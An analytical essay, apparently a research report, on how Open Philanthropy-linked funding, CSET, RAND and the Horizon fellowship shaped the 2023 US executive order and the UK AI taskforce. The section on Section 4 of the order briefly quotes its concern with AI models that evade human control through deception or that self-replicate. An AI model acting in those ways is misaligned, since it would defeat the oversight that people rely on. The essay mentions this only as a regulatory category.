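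Matheny became head of RAND after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy then gave money to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the $5.5 million of April 2023 as a gift to spend at his discretion, and praises his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy described the October gift in the same way. A donor who gives money on those terms trusts the recipient's judgement and gives up control over the details. RAND could have spent some of the April gift before the executive order, on which its staff gave advice.

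### The Horizon fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, helped to launch CSET and recruit its staff. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that in 2019 he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He said they were risky to hire and there were few programmes he could send them to. He then set up a fellowship that gives such people about ten weeks of part-time training, introduces them to government offices and think tanks, and pays them for a year or two once a host accepts them. In the Chronicle's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said most fellows received a basic salary of $105,000.

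Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and paid almost $3 million for its 2022 class. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists the same sum and two other foundation grants for that year, of $125,000 and $10,000. The filings do not cover every donor. The Washington Examiner says that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which wealthy people can give anonymously, has added millions more. Even so, while Horizon had many donors in 2023, as it claims, most of its money came from Good Ventures.

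Lazzaro relayed details of where the dozen or more fellows reported by Politico worked in October 2023, naming nine offices, six of them in Congress. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow. So did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

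Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023. The White House obtained the voluntary commitments and issued the executive order, while most of the offices that alarmed Politico's readers were in Congress and so could not have written either. Blumenthal announced a plan to license AI developers, the kind of measure the critics feared, but it never became law.

Horizon wrote, in a line quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that its 2023 fellows were starting work that summer. They therefore started at about the time of the voluntary commitments in July and had at most a few months before the order. The 2022 class had longer. A new fellow could have written something important in those months, but the programme's later and larger figures don't show its reach in 2023. The Washington Examiner's total of nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices covers several years, as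 does the figure of more than 50 placements in Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

Horizon denies that it pursues policy goals, citing its rules. It refuses money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes. Hosts supervise and direct the fellows' work, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on the jobs board PCDN. Zwetsloot's examples of that work included auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology infrastructure in Africa and helping to run the government's distribution of free Covid tests.

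These rules would stop a donor from ordering a fellow to insert a clause, but they do less about selection. Open Philanthropy could support the programme because it expected technically trained people to take AI risks more seriously than the average congressional aide, without ever mentioning a policy. The fellows do not all think alike, however. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some of them doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

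### Fellows with other paymasters

Congress has long taken on staff whom someone else pays. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) said the organisation would place 24 technologists in Congress that year, more than the minimum number of Horizon fellows Politico counted across Washington. One worked on AI research and standards for the majority staff of the House Science Committee. An earlier list, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2023), includes a fellow working on AI for the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and another working on AI ethics for Representative Jamaal Bowman. So TechCongress had people on both committees where Politico had found Horizon fellows.

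TechCongress had other donors, such as Democracy Fund, which paid for one fellowship through a grant (*New America Foundation*). But TechCongress is not a wholly independent comparison, because Impala's grants database profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $240,000 from Horizon to the TechCongress Foundation, without a date.

Other fellowship programmes do not specialise in AI. The American Political Science Association's list for 2023–24 includes fellows placed with senators as politically different as Marco Rubio and Elizabeth Warren. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute had sixteen policy fellows in 2022–23. In *2022-2023 Public Policy Fellows*, it thanked Google, Meta and Amazon for their support, along with Coca-Cola's foundation, BP and the tobacco company Altria. This shows that technology companies helped to pay for congressional fellowships, but not that any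 of the sixteen fellows worked on AI.

The closest parallel comes from AI ethics. Ford Foundation's *The Corporation of Haverford College* records $209,500 for an assignment to OSTP from July 2021 to December 2022, to provide expertise on how new technologies affect democracy and equity. OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights during that assignment, in October 2022. Ford's grant record does not name the expert or mention the Blueprint, so it is no better evidence about drafting than the Buchanan documents. Open Philanthropy lists two grants of similar size for policy fellowships at Georgetown, $246,564 in 2021 and $239,061 in 2022. Any judgment that the practice is improper has to apply to both foundations.

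A list from Pirate Wires, a technology news site, suggests that known placements from the safety network made up a minority of the people who worked on AI policy. The site followed up 35 former Biden staff whose work had involved AI policy, and ten more from an office in the Defense Department. The list is one outlet's selection and probably leaves out many junior officials. Headcount is also an imperfect measure of influence, since one well-placed adviser may matter more than ten fellows.

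### From "funded" to "manufactured"

Together, the records give the critics considerable evidence. One couple's fortune paid for almost all of CSET. Its founder, Matheny, went to the White House and brought in a colleague from CSET. Of two other CSET alumni, one co-founded Horizon and the other became its senior director for programmes. Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time, and its fellows worked for the senators leading on AI. When Matheny took over RAND, he received $16 million from the same fortune to spend as he chose. An official who consulted CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow might have thought that three separate sources agreed, when one donor had supported all three. This could happen without anyone in the network lying or following orders.

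Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the political version of this argument in 2024. In letters quoted by the Washington Examiner, he told federal agencies that there were "reasonable concerns" that borrowed staff were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He named Moskovitz and said that large AI companies were using the arrangement to hold back competitors. The quoted passages describe a risk in how the government hired people, but they do not identify a policy that would have been different without the borrowed staff. Cruz had also said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, a remark Founders Pledge quoted when it recommended Horizon to donors.

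In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) criticise the rhetoric more than the staffing. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, and argue that talk of extinction crowds out reasoned debate and pushes politicians towards rules that will stifle useful inventions.

The critics disagree about what the harm is. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors expect too many rules, Raji expected rules that missed the harms AI was already doing, and Cruz saw rules that suited big companies. Almost any policy would confirm one of these complaints, so the fact that governments adopted a policy on catastrophic risk does not prove that money manufactured the agenda. What the people involved believed before the grants would be better evidence.

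Matheny had held senior posts in intelligence before CSET existed, and Open Philanthropy chose him in part because he was already "unusually attentive" to the risks of new technologies. Zwetsloot decided that AI might transform society while writing his doctorate, before he joined CSET. Open Philanthropy seems to have supported people who already held these views rather than persuaded them. It described Buchanan in 2019 as an expert on cybersecurity and statecraft, but by 2021 he was running a project on AI. The money may well have changed what he worked on, whether or not it changed his opinions.

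Bringing people into government who would otherwise have stayed out can change policy as much as changing people's minds. The grants probably mattered most for the people with the least power. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, so a White House looking for an AI expert could have found him without CSET. The Horizon fellows were outsiders, and those whom Founders Pledge interviewed said the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. They may have exaggerated, since they were satisfied participants talking to an organisation that advises donors. But Zwetsloot's account of the hiring problem makes their claim believable, which suggests that field-building most clearly affected who became a junior adviser.

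People with no grants also became alarmed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent the previous decade at Google. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues collected examples of extreme rhetoric, some of which came from the safety network, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. Others came from well outside it. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, wanted a pause of several years, and Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban. Cuenco's article appeared in late April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it is better evidence that the alarm had spread than that he became alarmed independently.

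Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also put the turning point in press coverage before that letter. Early articles about the new AI tools covered copyright in AI-generated images and students who used ChatGPT to cheat. The tone changed in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to break up his marriage. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors are critics of the network, but by their chronology the chatbot caused the shift in attention and the network only supplied some of the vocabulary afterwards.

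The sceptical Horizon fellows are some evidence that the donor was not directing an agenda, since one would expect its grantees to keep to it. Chip restrictions are harder to classify. Many effective altruists supported them as a way to limit risk, but the restrictions were also an attempt to stay ahead of China, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy had warned that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could increase the worst risks. The funder also supported work that fits poorly with the idea of a campaign against technology. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)* records a grant of $7.8 million over three years, awarded in March 2023, to a think tank that works on scientific progress and high-skill immigration.

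In October 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction von der Leyen had quoted a month earlier. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Grant ay-QHBK0mk*, labels this an "exit grant", a term funders normally use for a final payment. Open Philanthropy's reasons are unknown, and the centre may have found other backers. But a donor in control of a campaign would have had little obvious reason to stop funding the organisation that had just produced the campaign's most successful statement.

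## Who drafted the US executive order

Of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded, RAND was the most closely involved in drafting Executive Order 14110. Its researchers gave the White House material for the order, and in 2024 Senator Cruz accused the think tank of an "outsized role" in writing it, especially Section 4, which placed new duties on developers of the largest models. He relies partly on statements by the people involved and partly on similarities between texts, which anyone can check.

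### What Section 4 required of companies

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, defines the term "dual-use foundation model", around which the drafters built Section 4. A foundation model is one that a company trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an older label for technology with civilian and military applications. To count, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples: helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software automatically,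 and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example put an old worry of a few small institutes, that people might lose control of AI, into a presidential order. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against misuse.

A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, but it knows how much computation it plans to use. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

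A developer above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until there was federal guidance on these tests, developers had to report their findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The seven companies had promised the White House in July that they would test for biological and cyber dangers, so part of this requirement made an earlier promise mandatory. Section 4 did not require a licence or give officials the power to delay a release.

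The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. This let the White House impose the duty without a new law from Congress. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting the reports.

Section 4 also dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies, on a different legal basis. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model, and requiring foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. The drafters relied on a national emergency over cyber attacks that dated from 2015, and took their definitions from an order Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. This part of Section 4 clearly grew out of government policy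 on hacking that predated ChatGPT.

### What RAND has said about its part

Cruz made the most detailed public accusation in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. According to Cruz's summary of a December 2023 Politico report, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4.

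Cruz's letter is hostile, and much of it concerns the alleged censorship of social media. Some of it is wrong. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, but the reporting requirement applied only to models of a size that no developer had yet reached. His summary of Politico's reporting therefore deserves some caution, though readers can check it against the published article.

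RAND gave another account in 2025, in response to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*. A spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" at the request of policymakers. This account differs greatly in emphasis from the earlier statements but does not strictly contradict them, since Matheny could have announced his staff's work without doing any of it.

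In October 2023 RAND had good reason to boast of helping with a prominent presidential order. By 2025 it had reason to play its part down, because it runs four research centres for the federal government and Trump had scrapped the order on his first day back in office, as The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* recalls. The spokesperson still conceded that RAND's researchers had informed the order. RAND was under political attack and had little to gain from admitting this unless it was true, so the admission is better evidence than the boast.

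The statements don't show how much RAND wrote. If an adviser sends a list of recommendations, officials choose what to include and write the text themselves. Sending finished paragraphs gives the adviser a larger part in the drafting, because a busy official may amend them instead of starting again. Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked or advised on the order. A full answer, or the drafts themselves, would be far better evidence than either side's public statements.

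### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had given to Congress, a claim that can be checked without inside knowledge. Alstott had worked on AI and biosecurity at IARPA and then at the White House science office and the National Security Council before he joined RAND. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Dewey Murdick of CSET was a witness on the same panel, according to the hearing record (Senate Homeland Security Committee 2023, *Advanced Technology*), so the senators heard from two organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded.

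Alstott told them that AI models could already help non-state groups with biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone attacker would eventually be able to cause a pandemic. He asked for oversight at each stage of a model's life, from the chips to the release. The table compares his recommendations with the order, which was issued 41 days later.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
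|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; Commerce proposes rules on identifying foreign cloud customers; no security standard | Partial |
| Developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations against theft and leaks | The same figure, but developers only report what protection they have | Figure yes, duty no |
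| Independent assessors examine these models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back | No |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | None | No |
| Sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines check who their customers are | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from those that follow it | Partial |
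| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening, with no set length | Mostly |

Cruz's claim is therefore false as he stated it. Two of Alstott's six recommendations do not appear in Section 4. One of these was his most demanding, an independent assessment with the power to hold models back, which he had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The claim is closer to the truth if it refers only to subject matter, because Section 4 does cover computing clusters, the security of large models and gene synthesis, all of which Alstott raised.

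The missing items are not strong evidence against RAND's influence either. Alstott was speaking to legislators, who can create a licensing power or protect companies from liability by statute, while a president acting alone has fewer powers. A RAND adviser could have sent the White House everything it was able to use and still asked senators for the rest.

The shared figure of 10^26 is the most striking match, but the date of the testimony makes it much weaker evidence, because by 19 September the White House was well into its work. If RAND's researchers were already helping, Alstott may have given the drafters the number, learned it from them, or taken it from a discussion where everybody was using it. He justified the figure in his testimony only by saying that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before". Anyone who wanted a rule that covered the next generation of models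 but not the present one could have chosen the same round number.

The order set a higher threshold for computing clusters than Alstott had suggested to the senators. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Reaching the order's threshold would have taken roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, five to ten times Alstott's figure. Even if he was passing on what he knew of the draft elsewhere in his testimony, he was not doing so with this figure. Someone involved in the process preferred a looser rule than he had asked for.

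### What people were proposing in April 2023

Documents from before the drafting are more useful, and two of them appeared within three days of each other. On 17 April, Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of measures that he thought would reduce existential risk. He wanted the government to track advanced chips, license the largest clusters and the development of frontier models, and require strict security and outside testing for those models. He also suggested export controls on the models, clearer liability for developers, compulsory accident reporting and a way to shut down large clusters in an emergency. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, reproduced the list that month in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023).

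Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's. Section 4 of the order contains weaker versions of about a third of the list. It required companies to report clusters, large training runs, security measures and test results, but left out the licences, liability rules, export controls on models and off switch that Muehlhauser wanted. The order's second principle also called for more investment in AI research and capacity, whereas he guessed that subsidies for American chip-making and AI research did more harm than good because they might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. The order would have looked different if he had been able to dictate it.

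He also wrote that none of the ideas were original to him, that none were detailed enough to implement immediately, and that experts had begun drafting the details for most of them. So by April 2023 a circle of people was already working on rules triggered by computation, as the preparation account predicts. His remark also leaves no way to credit any one of them with the basic idea.

Matheny's testimony matches the order more closely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, six months before the order, Matheny (2023) suggested that the Defense Department use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Section 4 of the order uses the same act to require reports on the same three things. Matheny also recommended that cloud companies check the identity of all customers before they train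 large models, whereas Section 4 covers only foreign customers.

Matheny suggested thresholds of 1,000 chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. He did not define a bit operation, but if one counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers involved, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, which is within a factor of two of the order's 10^26. The cluster threshold rose much more, from 1,000 chips in Matheny's testimony to 10,000 in Alstott's and well above that in the order.

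In the earlier example of a think tank and a government clause, which used invented figures, a close match with early advice raised the odds of borrowing to 7 to 1. Matheny's testimony is the nearest real counterpart. The odds in this case depend on how likely officials were to arrive at the same combination on their own. A government lawyer who needs a power over industry and cannot wait for Congress would naturally look to the Defense Production Act, so the legal basis alone proves little. Using the Act to collect reports on clusters, training runs and models together is a less obvious step. If a 2022 White House memo proposing the same thing were found, the odds would fall most of the way back to even.

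Such a memo could well exist. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security until he took over RAND in July 2022. Alstott had worked there on the same subjects. They may have taken the idea of reporting with them when they left, and their former colleagues may have kept it. If so, the testimony and the order resemble each other because some officials and former officials already agreed on reporting before RAND gave its advice in 2023.

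Some features of Section 4 appear in neither RAND testimony. Neither Matheny nor Alstott proposed a lower threshold for biological data, mentioned testing for self-replication or for models that deceive their overseers, or used the term "dual-use foundation model". In their Senate testimony, both focused mainly on weapons, theft and foreign adversaries. The clauses closest to the safety network's characteristic fear, loss of human control, must have reached the order some other way, possibly through RAND's unpublished drafts or through the companies.

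The worries about weapons had other sources too. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office under Biden, was asked about the dangers that a new Trump order addressed in KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026). She said that industry leaders and academic researchers had warned the government about cyber, chemical and biological risks, which officials had known about "for a very long time". She did not name the researchers, some of whom may have held grants from the network's donors. But her office had been closer to the AI ethics field than to the safety network, and she did not present the danger of AI-assisted weapons as the idea of one faction.

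### The rest of the order

Section 4 takes up about eight of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the reporting duty on developers and cluster owners, with its thresholds, fits on one. Pirate Wires, citing the Brookings Institution, calls the order the longest executive order ever written. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*, a tracker from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts 150 separate requirements in it, and the reporting duty is one of them, or a handful if split finely. Some parts of Section 4 have little to do with catastrophe, such as the work on labelling AI-generated images and text.

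The drafters named some of their sources for the rest. In the principle on civil rights, they wrote that the administration would build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, a framework for managing AI risks that the federal standards institute issued in January 2023, and a February 2023 order on racial equity. All three predate the public alarm about extinction in the spring of 2023, and the Blueprint predates ChatGPT. The Blueprint also made data privacy one of its principles, and the order devotes another principle to privacy and defines techniques for analysing data without exposing it.

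The order cites no earlier document for its principle on labour. It says that workers need a seat at the table, "including through collective bargaining", and tells agencies to consider the views of labour unions. This is ordinary language for a Democratic administration on good terms with the unions, and nothing like it appears in the lists that Muehlhauser, Matheny and Alstott drew up.

The immigration measures look like work the agencies had already begun. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to "continue its rulemaking process" on the H-1B visa for skilled workers, and the State Department to consider updating a skills list from 2009. Influence from the network's donors cannot be ruled out, however. Good Ventures was funding the Institute for Progress, which works on high-skill immigration, and Muehlhauser, who had doubts about boosting the American industry, thought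 that admitting more skilled people might be an exception. But employers and universities had wanted easier visas for their recruits long before anyone gave grants for AI policy.

Donors other than Open Philanthropy also had ties to the White House, although its critics tend to describe it as the only one that did. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of a man who became chief of staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. After Biden signed the order, Harris announced $200 million from foundations for responsible AI. In Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), a senior vice president of another funder welcomed the money and praised the order for supporting workers and innovation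 as well as setting safety standards.

The order's text is evidence against the critics' claim that the catastrophe agenda crowded out other work. If money had displaced the concerns of Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his colleagues, the president would probably not have named their Blueprint in the order and given civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy a principle each. A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Earlier drafts might have contained stronger clauses on discrimination, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing those drafts.

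The order's parts also differ in legal force. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a Georgetown-linked database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government, not private companies. The reporting duty is the main exception. So the worry about dangerous models produced a compulsory duty on companies, while the principle on civil rights mostly produced instructions to officials. A critic could fairly call this unequal, but it also has a legal explanation. The Defense Production Act exists for national defence, so a lawyer could much more easily use it to justify requiring reports on bioweapons than reports on biased hiring software.

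### Influence on one group of clauses

The evidence that RAND's researchers contributed to the order is close to conclusive. RAND admitted it when doing so was inconvenient, and the testimony of two of its people resembles Section 4 in substance. The evidence that RAND originated the reporting duty is weaker. The April testimony shows that the proposal existed well before the order, as the claim requires, and the shared statute and list of objects add some support. But the White House's own staff may have thought of it first. The September testimony adds hardly anything.

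This evidence concerns only part of the order's content. Nothing in RAND's statements or in Cruz's letter suggests that the think tank persuaded Biden to issue an order. The order had 150 requirements, most of them on other subjects, and would surely have appeared without the clause on 10^26 operations. The reasons Biden wanted an order lie in the events of that spring and summer. RAND's statement that its researchers responded to requests fits Berger's view that officials used expertise that was ready when they needed it, but no public record shows how much time this help saved.

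It is harder to establish how much field-building contributed to RAND's advice than that RAND gave it. RAND had worked for the government for 75 years. Given his record, Matheny would probably have testified in April 2023 even without Open Philanthropy's money, since its first grant to RAND that year dates from the same month. The money could have mattered afterwards by paying for the researchers who answered the White House's requests over the summer, but the published grant records do not show who those researchers were or which funds paid their salaries.

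Some people in the safety network also had roles at an AI company, which makes credit harder still to assign. Cruz noted in his letter that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Muehlhauser disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay. Anthropic was also among the firms likely to cross the reporting threshold. A clause that matches a proposal from people with both roles cannot show on whose behalf they made it.

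## Who shaped the British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government changed its AI policy more than the American government did between its March white paper and the November summit. The change is easier to date than the drafting of the executive order, because ministers published documents at most stages, including a list of people who were helping them. It is harder to tell who wrote these documents, because British policy papers appear in the name of a minister or department and seldom credit the officials who wrote them.

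### One box in the March white paper

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. In her foreword, she mentioned risks to physical safety, mental health, national security and jobs. A box in the paper described a proposed central unit for monitoring risks, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence and AI-related threats to biosecurity. Ministers wrote in the next paragraph that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk, and elsewhere that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models.

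ChatGPT had been out for four months when the white paper was published, and the paper's footnotes cite several articles about it. The white paper still treated extinction as a remote possibility for a unit to monitor. This counts against the simple version of the chatbot explanation, in which a government sees the product and begins to fear catastrophe. But white papers take a long time to write, and this one grew out of a 2022 policy paper, so its text may have lagged behind ministers' views in late March.

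In the white paper, the UK government also suggested monitoring large language models by the amount of computation used to train them, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Three weeks later, Matheny proposed reports on training runs to a Senate subcommittee, and the idea soon became American policy. For the suggestion, the white paper's drafters cited a 2022 submission from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, to a government review of computing. They also cited a 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic's Jack Clark, a CSET report on AI accidents, and dozens of sources with no connection to catastrophic risk.

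The white paper's footnote is close to conclusive evidence that a think tank worried about catastrophe got an idea into a government text. The American record has no such citation for the order's threshold. Yet the United States imposed a reporting duty in 2023 and Britain did not. The white paper also weakens the case that the White House took the idea from RAND, because by March the idea was in print in British policy and American officials could have come across it in many places. It does less to weaken the case that the idea came from the wider circle of people worried about catastrophic risk, because the British had found it there.

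Members of that circle sounded pleased with the paper. A researcher on a programme shared by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a sister institute at Cambridge found it "encouraging" that the monitoring unit would cover existential risks, and looked forward to advising on it. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules. These don't read like the reactions of people who had written the passages, although a discreet co-author would probably have said much the same.

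### A taskforce for growth and public services

The taskforce began as an industrial project. Ministers announced it in March as part of a review of foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. In the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, they promised economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capabilities in foundation models. The first pilots in public services were to start within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a global standard-bearer for AI safety, and Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop. But they argued for safety on the grounds that people and businesses would adopt the technology only if they trusted it.

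One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, took the announcement the same way. Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, wrote the next day that the main motive appeared to be speeding up economic growth. One post is slight evidence, but this reader did not see the announcement as a victory for the safety network.

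The press release named one adviser, Matt Clifford, who chaired a new state agency for ambitious research. He would help the prime minister and Donelan develop the taskforce until they found someone to run it. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and came from venture capital, not from an organisation that worked on catastrophic risk.

Eight weeks later the taskforce's priority had changed. On 18 June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the new chair would concentrate on safety research in the coming months, in time for a global summit on AI safety. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or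 tools for making them safe. Ministers still talked about growth, but they no longer led with pilots in schools and hospitals. The decisive change therefore came between 24 April and 18 June, and the best-documented event in that period is a meeting at Downing Street.

### What Sunak asked on 24 May

On 24 May Rishi Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day. The National (2023) quoted the statement's passage on risks, which ranged "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Existential risk, which the white paper had presented eight weeks earlier as a low-probability example in a box, was now on the prime minister's agenda with three leading AI developers.

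Perrigo gave a fuller account of the meeting twenty months later, in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After discussing the opportunities for Britain, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why the chief executives had signed what he saw as a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the summit and got each to agree to give the government access to new models before release.

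The declaration is recognisably the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but by the usual dating the centre published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The organisers had to collect signatures before publishing, so the three chief executives might already have signed, and somebody might have shown Sunak's staff an advance copy. Or the two sources might have merged the meeting with a later conversation, or with what was widely known about the three men by the end of May. TIME also describes the summit as already planned for November when Sunak issued his invitation, but the government's announcement of 18 June said only "later this year". Perrigo may have added the month with hindsight.

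The joint statement shows that existential risk came up at the meeting, and the two sources may be right that Sunak pressed the subject. The six-day gap matters because it bears on whether he had already read the safety network's statement. If he had, that text helped to move a prime minister, which is roughly what the preparation account needs. If he had not, his interest came from somewhere else, and the statement arrived in time to reinforce it. A briefing note for the meeting would settle the point, but it is not public. Until it is, the recollections are better evidence than the joint statement for the mood in the room, but weaker evidence for the order of events.

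TIME's account complicates the company explanation too. If the firms were trying to steer the government towards distant risks, we would expect them to raise the subject, but Sunak raised it himself. He was asking about something the chief executives were said to have signed, though, so they may have steered him without planning to. Less than three weeks later he told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", a description that covers company heads as well as independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton.

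According to the same article, a small team in Downing Street had agreed with the companies on "early or priority access" to their models without settling what the phrase meant. The government then asked for the models' weights, the trained parameters that are an AI company's most valuable asset, and the companies refused. Officials found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. In return, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or to make individual testers identify themselves. The officials acted with some independence from the companies, but they had little to bargain with once the companies refused.

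### Who joined after the turn

Hogarth published the taskforce's first progress report on 7 September 2023, the day he renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The report listed its advisers, researchers and partner organisations (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The table sorts them by whether they came from the safety network's circle, which is a judgement about their careers and funding, not about how they behaved in the job.

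| Role | Close to the safety network | Mainly from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center | Yoshua Bengio; Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor; Matt Clifford |
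| Academic researchers | David Krueger (Cambridge) | Yarin Gal (Oxford) |
| Partner organisations | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, Center for AI Safety | Trail of Bits, Collective Intelligence Project |
| Former workplaces of staff | Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Center for Human-Compatible AI | DeepMind, Microsoft |

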